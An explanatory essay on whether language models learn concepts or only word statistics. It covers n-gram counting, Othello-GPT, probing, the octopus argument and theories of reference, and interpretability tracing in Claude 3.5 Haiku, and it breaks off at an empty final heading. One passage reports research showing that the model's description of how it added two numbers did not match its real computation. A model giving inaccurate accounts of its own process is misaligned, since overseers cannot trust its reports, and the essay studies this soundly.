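# Whether language models handle ideas or only words: concepts, intent and evidence in current systems

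## What it would mean for a language model to understand

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. They hold conversations, write software, solve hard mathematics problems and answer questions on almost any subject, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think a model works only with words, and that it can sound knowledgeable just by having learned, on an enormous scale, which words go together. Others think that learning to predict text well has given models something closer to ideas, which they can apply to situations nobody has written about. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a model, because a model that has learned only word patterns is likely to fail when a problem takes an unfamiliar form.

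### How developers build a language model

A language model is built on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The network reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Words aren't always split according to meaning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list, layer by layer, based on the other tokens. The list for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the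 text and runs the network again.

The weights get their values in pretraining. Developers feed the network a body of text, often trillions of words, compare each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make that token slightly more probable. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the result "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, the model may well continue with more questions instead of an answer.

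Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it further on model conversations, on answers that human raters have ranked, and on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Much of that extra computing goes into reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and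 settled on the coffee bean.

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system, and takes many steps towards a goal the user has set. The surrounding software passes the result of each step back to the model, which then chooses the next step.

### What the training task leaves open

A language model learns by predicting tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. The task determines what training rewards, but the network can arrive at any method that earns the reward, and post-training also rewards other things. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, whose only objectives are survival and reproduction, but which produced animals that guard territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce sophisticated behavior,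 but it is not evidence that language models have acquired anything sophisticated.

The crudest way to predict text is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model estimates the next word from the few words before it. For pairs of words the rule is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where C is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, work through three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. The method picks up more than one might expect. In 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does, which is a fact about diners and has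 nothing to do with grammar. What defeats counting is novelty. People constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and even the whole web has no useful counts for those.

Regularities of this sort, in which words or symbols occur together, are surface patterns. A system could also predict text by representing what the text is about. The clearest demonstration comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that the researchers could read the position on the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip one square, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. They could not have done this with a table of move sequences, because it contains no representation of the board. A world model is an internal representation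 of this kind, which can be used to answer many different questions about some part of the world. Othello-GPT's world model is messy, though. Later work found a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure. Othello is also a closed world with few rules, unlike ordinary language.

Some striking evidence from models of ordinary text supports the view that they track word statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of pretraining. Three simple measures accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. As training went on, the predictions tracked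 longer n-grams more closely and shorter ones less closely.

It would be easy to read too much into this. The models were small by current standards (at most 12 billion weights) and had no post-training. The third measure, closeness in meaning, is already a rough stand-in for what the text is about. On most words of ordinary prose, a system that is good at counting word patterns and one that understands the text would make much the same prediction, so the few words where they differ barely affect the total. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) found that counting rules often describe predictions on simple collections of text. It also claimed that the leading models go well beyond such rules, but it presented this as intuitively clear and did not measure it.

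### Concepts, understanding and "pattern matching"

A concept is a representation of a kind of thing or relation that a system can use consistently across wordings, languages and tasks. Someone with the concept of debt recognises a debt in a bank contract and in a French novel, and draws the same conclusions from both. A system understands a subject to the extent that it has the subject's concepts, represents how they are related, and uses them to reach correct answers, including in cases unlike any it has met before.

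The definition combines internal structure and performance, but a system can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with test scores must prefer LOOK-UP, while one who looks for a grasp of the underlying relation will prefer EQUATION. If the test includes a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no answer, and the disagreement largely goes away. This is why so many experiments test language models on unfamiliar cases. Philosophers have a separate dispute about whether words learned from text alone can mean anything. They also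 disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, and none of these experiments helps answer that question.

Calling what models do "pattern matching", as sceptics often do, does not by itself rule out reasoning. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is matching a pattern, and so is inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whatever P and Q are about. A system that applied such rules of logic reliably would be reasoning by many people's standards. The important questions are how abstract the patterns are and whether they still hold when the subject matter changes.

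People do not fully meet that standard either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave short everyday scenes to 142 people and 46 models. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it is not on the stove, but people and models both tended to get this wrong. People averaged 71% over all the scenes, against 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Inside models, the researchers found some units that responded to a scene's abstract structure and others that responded to its particular content. The models' answers resembled people's mainly because of the content-sensitive units. So an error that depends on the wording does not prove that a system has no abstract representation. The resemblance also does not prove that models and people reason alike, since the two most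 accurate models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, had less human patterns of answers.

### Evidence from behaviour and from mechanism

Behavioural evidence consists of a model's answers, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare models. It is easy to collect across many tasks. But a model may answer correctly because the test items were in its training text and it is repeating what it memorised, or because some superficial cue happens to go with the right answer.

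Keller and Eisenmann follow one example through several rounds of research. GPT-4 matched people on stories that test whether a reader can keep track of someone else's false belief, but the stories were old and had probably been in its training text. In 2023, before that result came out, the psychologist Tomer Ullman had altered a classic story, in which a bag labelled "chocolate" holds popcorn, by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label would fool the character. The model seemed to be using a shortcut, but other researchers later removed many such errors by spelling out what follows from a bag being transparent. The models may have lacked a fact about bags more than the idea of a false belief. Both models are several generations old, but the difficulty is a general one, because a model can fail a test of an ability it has or pass the test without having the ability.

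Mechanistic evidence comes from inside the network. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for saying that internal activity represents a thing. First, the activity must carry information about that thing, which researchers check by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract the information. Second, the model must use that information, which researchers check by altering the activity and seeing whether the model's answer changes to match.

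A probe alone can mislead. Researchers once trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements, so they had presumably latched on to something that merely tends to accompany truth. Information can also be present and make too little difference to the answer. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. (The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 points. The 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, which is a different quantity from the share of hazards caught, so the subtraction means little. There is still plainly a gap.)

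Tracing a whole chain of internal steps gives stronger but incomplete evidence. People cannot interpret many of the internal signals, and Keller and Eisenmann note that the method works only for some types of prompt. A clear trace of one answer also does not establish how the model reaches other answers.

### Two practical abilities

Concepts matter when they change what a system does, and two everyday abilities are good tests of whether they do. One is inferring what a person wants from what they ask. The stated request is what a user literally asks for, and the intended request is the goal the user is trying to reach. Suppose someone writes, "My vegan sister is coming on Saturday. Give me a lasagne recipe." Any lasagne recipe would satisfy the stated request, but the intended request is for one the sister can eat.

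The other ability is changing one's mind by as much as the evidence warrants. Suppose a man is 80% sure that the corner shop opens on Sundays, and a neighbour tells him that it doesn't. If the neighbour is right about this kind of thing nine times in ten, the odds that the shop opens drop from 4:1 to 4:9, and the man should now be about 31% sure. If the neighbour is right only six times in ten, the man should still be about 73% sure. In either case, it would be a mistake to ignore the neighbour or to treat his word as final. In tests on language models, the model's answer before it is given the new evidence is the prior, and its answer afterwards is the posterior.

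### Three failures that look alike

Now suppose the assistant's lasagne has butter in the sauce. The model may not have grasped that vegans avoid butter, or it may have grasped this but not applied it when writing the recipe. If it is an agent planning the whole weekend, it may have left butter out of the recipe, then lost track of the restriction and put butter on the shopping list forty steps later. The cook sees butter in every case, but one can distinguish these failures by asking the model directly whether vegans eat butter and by repeating the restriction right beside the step that went wrong.

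In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) gave models a large set of science questions that each contained a fatal flaw, and compared how often the models noticed it when simply answering and when asked to look for one. One question concerned a deck with 543 club cards. GPT-4 did the arithmetic and answered 93, but when the researchers asked whether anything was wrong with the question, it pointed out that a standard deck has 13 clubs. Overall, GPT-4 noticed 34.9% of the flaws when simply answering and 88.1% when asked to look for one. For the older open model Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 10.8% and 95.0%. Some of that difference may be suggestibility, since every test question was faulty and a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Suggestibility is less likely to explain the card example, because GPT-4 gave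 the correct reason for its objection.

The same split appears when models weigh evidence. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen models read records of a source that reported the opposite of every result. Even after they had correctly identified the source as lying, they took its report at face value more than 80% of the time when a separate prompt asked them to choose between two options. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found this split to be the largest source of error for every strong system on a benchmark for agents, and traced it variously to not combining facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues and choosing the next sub-goal poorly.

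Showing that a model lost an instruction over a long task requires checking first that it could follow the instruction at all. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examines 187 responses in which a model completed a task correctly but broke a formatting rule that it had followed when given the rule alone. In 55 of them, the model followed the rule for the first part of the work and dropped it when it moved to the next task. In another 44, it wrote the required ending in the middle of the response and kept writing. Agents have more opportunities to lose instructions. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes one that researches a topic on the web and, by the time it edits the document, has dropped a formatting requirement given at the start of the job.

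"Losing" may be too simple a word for some of these cases. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes whether a model can still retrieve an earlier instruction from whether the instruction still governs what it writes. If the agent buys butter but can still quote the vegan restriction when asked, the failure is closer to grasping the restriction without acting on it than to forgetting it.

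## The octopus argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Saying that a model forgot or ignored what a vegan eats assumes that it once understood this. Some linguists and philosophers think no language model understands such things, because text alone cannot teach what words are about. The best-known argument for this view is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Bender and Koller. The leading models then were BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. But if the argument is sound, it applies to any system that learns only by predicting text, regardless of the system's size or how much text it gets.

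### The islanders and the octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but he knows no English and can't see the islands. He eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. He also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can often replace each other. Still, he could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, because he has never observed the things A and B write about.

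Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, posing as B. Small talk goes well, since it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but they occur in the same sort of message as "mango" and "nail". B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A accepts the reply as meaningful. In Bender and Koller's view, A supplies all the meaning herself, because people who send English sentences usually mean something by them and she assumes that O does too.

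Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and frantically asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, and A would discover his deception if the bear did not kill her first. The two linguists gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The argument behind the story rests on a definition. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is whatever a person uses the form to get across. As a set of pairs,

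$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. "Open the window!" goes with a wish about an actual window. Words also have standing meanings that stay the same from one use to the next, and Bender and Koller hold that these too connect language to something outside it. The argument then runs:

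1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A learner cannot learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
3. A language model's training data show only expressions.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The bear example adds a separate prediction, that a system trained only on form will eventually respond in a way that shows it hasn't learned meaning. This prediction could fail even if the argument is sound. Current chat assistants answer questions like A's sensibly, which counts against the prediction. This evidence isn't decisive, because the web is full of advice about bears and these assistants have learned from more than text.

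### Forerunners and the parrot

The octopus argument has two well-known predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese, in a room with Chinese books and rules for using them. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce good answers. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing inside it does. Ten years later Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem: someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition only leads to more Chinese words.

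Searle assumes the room gives perfect answers, so no test of its answers could prove him wrong. Bender and Koller's claim is easier to disprove, because they say that a system with access only to form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

The octopus paper's better-known successor is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. They wrote mainly about the environmental impact and financial cost of training the models, and about bias in huge collections of web text. In one passage they described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance). *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a hostile critique by Gyges,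 complains that this should have been at least two papers, one about ethics and one about meaning. That seems fair, since a reader can accept everything in the 2021 paper about environmental impact, cost and bias but reject its claim about meaning.

The paper's authors no longer use the phrase in the same way. Margaret Mitchell, one of them, published a post in March 2026 titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell says that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots, and that the phrase was designed to name the mistake of concluding that a program is intelligent because people associate fluent language with intelligence. The essay accepts that this is a mistake but questions whether the phrase originally referred to it. The 2021 definition describes what a model does, and the warning about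 how people read fluent text comes in the next paragraph.

Bender's own comments are less accommodating. In a lecture covered by the student newspaper The Student Life in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this can't be right, because luck does not explain how models now solve research problems in mathematics. The claim is easier to defend if it is only about pretraining, since post-training on problems with checkable answers does reward being right.

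### Meaning as a word's place among other words

Someone who knows the word "widow" knows that a widow was married and that her spouse has died. This is inferential meaning, a word's relations to other words and the conclusions that follow from them. Referential meaning is the link between a word and the things it is about. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) uses this distinction to organize the debate. On Søgaard's account, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models have inferential meaning but lack referential meaning. They also pointed out that many meaningful words have no discernible referent. Nobody can point to a Tuesday, for example, or to the square root of seven. If knowing such words largely means knowing how they relate to other words, then meaning is not always a relation to something outside language, and text could teach a good deal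 of it.

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that relations among words can constitute meaning. They replied that these relations are only a kind of deep syntax, and that calling them meaning leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. They did allow that models learn which words are similar in meaning, but called this a weak reflection of actual meaning. Their reply depends on their definition of meaning, which is the point in dispute.

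An anonymous essay, *Language Models and Meaning*, gives an answer that does not depend on the definition. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what the word means, while "a scalpel is sharp" is true because of what scalpels are like. The essay argues that to a system that has only seen text, both are only probable strings, and the system cannot tell which is which. Without that distinction, it lacks even the internal part of meaning.

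This argument has several problems. Text contains clues to the difference, because people write about blunt scalpels and about sharpening them, but hardly ever about scalpels that aren't instruments. Philosophers have also argued since the 1950s over whether any sharp line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact, so requiring a machine to draw one is demanding. The essay infers what a trained model cannot do from what training rewards, which is the redescription fallacy again. It also doesn't test whether models draw the distinction, although such a test is possible.

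The same essay points out that a model's summaries and translations impress only people who already know the language. This resembles the way A reads sense into O's replies. A generous reader can find "Cool idea, great job!" thoughtful, but a catapult built from a bad design will fail however generously the reader interprets the instructions.

In support of inferential meaning, Søgaard argues that models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to guess, and that such guessing "requires semantics". The point about memorisation is sound. It also refutes Bender and Koller's suggestion that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since the octopus could learn rules instead. But it does not show that guessing requires semantics. Simple counting models can also be made to give sensible probabilities to word sequences they have never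 seen, and nobody thinks they understand the words. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a model's guesses draw on meanings or on cruder regularities.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Bender and Koller give "When was Malala Yousafzai born?" as one example of a question about the real world. Most people who ask it have never met her. On a theory associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, they still refer to her because they learned the name from other speakers, in a chain that goes back to her. Søgaard counts Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) among those who extend this theory to language models. On this view, a model's words refer to things because they come from people who used them to refer to those things. The model does not need access to both the words and the things, because the people who wrote the text have already connected them.

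The octopus got "coconut" from A and B, so on this view he refers to coconuts when he types it. He still can't help with the catapult, because inherited reference may determine what a word is about but gives its user no knowledge of the thing.

Sceptics answer that repeating a name is not enough, because a speaker also has to mean something by it. In a sentence-by-sentence reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) grants that much of the training text consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener. But he argues that the text fails to capture the intent behind it, and he compares the model to a dog that can go to church but "cannot be Catholic". Intent is a reasonable condition for using a name, but requiring it moves the argument away from text, because a system with cameras and no intentions would also fail.

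Søgaard, who is not a sceptic, worries instead that the theory credits too many networks with reference. Suppose a network has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It stands in the same chain as the best model, so by this theory its words refer just as well. Or suppose two networks both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The chain is the same for both, though most people would say that only the first has learned anything about doors.

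### Matching the arrangement of words to the arrangement of things

Another reply to the argument is that one side of a relation can tell a learner something about the other. A network's list of numbers for a word can be pictured as a point in space, with words of related use lying near each other. Søgaard reviews evidence that these points form similar arrangements for different languages. The arrangements are so similar that researchers have aligned those of two languages and derived a bilingual dictionary without showing the software any translated sentences. Arrangements learned from text also resemble those that image-recognition networks learn from pictures. Søgaard and others, including Ellie Pavlick and Holger Lyre, take this to mean that structure alone can determine what words refer to, at least in principle. The point for "dog" does not itself resemble a dog, but its relations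 to the points for "cat" and "car" roughly match the relations of dogs to cats and cars.

Bender and Koller anticipated part of this. They wrote that if translation systems of this kind became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. That suggestion protects their conclusion, but it also means that translation can't be used to test it.

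Aligning English with German only connects text with text. Connecting text with pictures is more important, and the octopus paper includes a second thought experiment about it. A model learns from English text and, separately, from a large set of photographs with no captions. It is then shown a photograph and asked how many dogs are jumping. The paper calls this test ridiculous because nothing in the training links the words to the pictures. The alignment results suggest that the two could be linked through their similar arrangement. Matching "dog" to pictures of dogs is much less than counting the ones that jump, but it is more than the thought experiment allows.

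The older objection, which goes back to Max Newman in 1928, is that a match in structure is easy to find, because with enough freedom one can map almost any set of things on to any other of the same size. Søgaard replies that the network fixes the distances between words, which removes most of that freedom. A match could still be an accident that only researchers notice, so he adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's stricter condition that the match must help explain why the system succeeds. In several studies, models whose arrangements matched more closely also performed better. This is a correlation, and altering the arrangement to see whether performance drops would give better evidence.

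Even then, he claims only weak referential meaning, which is a link to some representation of the world, such as a set of images. He uses "strong referential meaning" for a link to the world itself.

### Training that is no longer text alone

Of the argument's premises, the one that fits current systems least well is that models receive only text. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and said their argument did not cover systems that get anything more. Developers now add images, human ratings and the results of actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" for models that process images, computer code and commands to tools as well as language.

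Bender and Koller defined the meaning of a Java program as the function it computes from inputs to outputs, and argued that a model could not learn this meaning from code alone. When someone pointed out that public code includes tests listing inputs with their correct outputs, they agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning from those tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Developers now do something very close to that when they train a model by running the programs it writes and rewarding it for the ones that work. By Bender and Koller's definition, a model trained this way can learn what Java programs mean.

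For ordinary language the gain is harder to judge. An assistant can look up whether a train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the train's status reaches the model as more text. A passenger reading the departures board also gets the status as text, but has seen trains. Companies use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader, so Salvaggio has most trouble accepting the 2021 passage's claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader.

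Another reply addresses the objection that text-only models lack a body or senses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2021 that people do not need any particular sense to form concepts, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) objects that he cannot show that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison demeans deafblind people. Keller is a poor example for his purpose because she learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand while she touched the things they named, which is a clear case of grounding.

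Bender and Koller also support their argument with research on children. They cite a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and an experiment in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. People therefore seem to need other people to learn a language, but it doesn't follow that every possible learner does, least of all one that reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes.

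As Søgaard presents them, Patrick Butlin (2021), and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), hold that a model with only pretraining does not refer to anything, while a chatbot can, because it has learned from feedback in exchanges with people. Søgaard finds this absurd. If post-training happened to leave every weight unchanged, the chatbot and the original model would be identical, yet only the chatbot and its copies would refer. But someone who thinks that reference depends on history can accept this result, just as we accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money because of where it came from.

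### What the parties disagree about

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions. They differ on whether models have inferential meaning, whether they have referential meaning, and what provides that referential meaning if they do.

| | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning | What secures reference | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | – | Searle; the octopus argument |
| 2 | Yes | No | – | Piantadosi and Hill |
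| 3 | Yes | Yes | A match between the model's internal structure and the world's | Pavlick; Lyre |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | A chain of use back to human speakers | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Chatbots only | Feedback from people | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard suspects that the first two camps disagree mostly about terminology. One calls the relations among words syntax and the other calls them inferential meaning, but both deny that the model's words refer to things in the world. A sceptic could fairly object that Søgaard's standard for inferential meaning is low, since it requires only a world model and he is willing to count a database of word relations as one. He favours a sixth position, on which reference can come from inside the model or from its history, depending on the word. A network can reproduce the structure of colour words, in which orange lies between red and yellow.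 But nothing about the name "James" identifies which James it refers to, so its reference depends on the historical chain.

### What an experiment could decide

Several of these claims can be tested. If a model has learned only regularities of form, removing those regularities should ruin its performance, and with early models it did. BERT judged arguments surprisingly well until researchers balanced out the words that hinted at the answers, and then its accuracy fell to chance. Othello-GPT, however, learned to represent the board from lists of moves, which is good evidence that sequences of symbols can teach the structure of what they describe, at least for a small and tidy world. Tests of current assistants are less useful here because nobody knows how much of their success comes from text.

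*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven versions of the parrot claim, and some of them cannot be tested. The crudest version, that a model only strings words together according to how often one followed another in its training text, is false of current models. The claim that apparent reasoning collapses on unfamiliar material is testable and, according to the essay, getting weaker. But some people hold that a speaker really makes a statement only if they can be held responsible for it, and no improvement in a model's answers would count against that view.

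Similarly, no experiment on two chatbots with identical weights could show that one's words refer to things and the other's don't, because the two give the same answers and have the same internal activity. Piantadosi and Hill call a word's role among other words its meaning, and whether they are right also depends on one's theory of meaning. But an experiment can show whether a model has learned that role well enough to draw the right conclusions in new cases.

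## Tracing how a model answers from the inside

A correct answer to a new question doesn't show how the model reached it. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Or it could have learned only that texts containing "Dallas" and "capital" tend to contain "Austin" too. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have to trace the model's computation to tell them apart. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024.

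### From neurons to a graph

Claude is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. Its other main layers consist of units called neurons, which process the information at each position. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share them.

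The researchers got round this by training a second network to imitate the neurons. It has 30 million units, and its training keeps nearly all of them inactive at any moment. Units that are active so rarely often respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers call these units features. They label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Some features respond to a particular word, others to a place, a sentiment or a step in some reasoning.

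For each prompt, the researchers then built a replacement model, which uses features in place of neurons and copies Claude's attention on that prompt unchanged. The features never reproduce the neurons' work exactly, so the replacement model also contains error terms that make up the difference, and nobody can interpret those. Because attention is fixed, the input to a feature t is a simple sum over whatever comes before it:

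$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active an earlier feature $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is the contribution of $s$ to $t$. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows. A complete graph is far too big to read, so the researchers delete the weak parts and group related features by hand. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in full.

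The graph describes the replacement model, and Claude itself might work differently. The last step is therefore to suppress or boost a group of features in Claude and see what changes. The researchers settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not relabel a feature to suit a result. Some of the predicted effects in the earlier layers are weak evidence, because the technique holds activity there at chosen values and so guarantees that they appear. A change in Claude's answer is much better evidence, and the researchers treat it that way.

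### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these two paths produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses this chain, so the model used both methods described above.

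Interventions on Claude supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could not have produced that answer. The step from state to capital must use whatever state the network currently represents, as one would expect of someone who knows what a capital is. Swapping in places that are not US states also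 worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

The same method shows that a model can plan ahead even though it predicts one token at a time. In one couplet, Claude rhymed "grab it" at the end of the first line with "rabbit" at the end of the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" changed how the second line led up to its last word. When the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or some plans may not have shown up in the features.

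### One circuit, three languages

A representation of Texas that works in a single English sentence is too narrow to count as much of a concept. To look for something more general, the researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs had the same core, in which features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. A separate set of features tracked the language and selected the right word in it. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, although only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned graphs.

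Researchers could change the operation, the concept it applied to, or the language without disturbing the other two. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with those for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing one language's features with another's produced the same answer in the new language. The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. These experiments changed what the model wrote by altering a shared representation, whereas the similar arrangements of words across languages that Søgaard reviewed were a correlation.

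The synonym swap flipped the answer only at about four times the normal level of activity, and the researchers used six times. Activity that strong may cause effects that never occur in ordinary use.

Three prompts are also a small sample, so the researchers ran a broader test on paragraphs about many subjects, with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages they compared A, the set of features active anywhere in one version, with B, the set active in the other:

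$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The baseline was a set of unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, and shared spelling can't explain it because those pairs have no alphabet in common. The shared features for largeness still connect more directly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, as if English were the default.

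### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

When Claude computes 36 + 59, two processes run side by side. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude then answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. It relies on a memorised table for the last digits, as many people do, but schools don't teach the rest of the procedure.

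The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same estimate and table. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately. So a model's description of its method is poor evidence of the method. But Claude answered this sum in one word, and a model that writes out the carrying before it answers may well use what it has written.

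Claude also uses this memorised table in text that doesn't mention addition. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where Claude had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. Some mechanism in the model must detect that addition is needed, and the researchers don't know how it works.

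### Concepts, facts and principles

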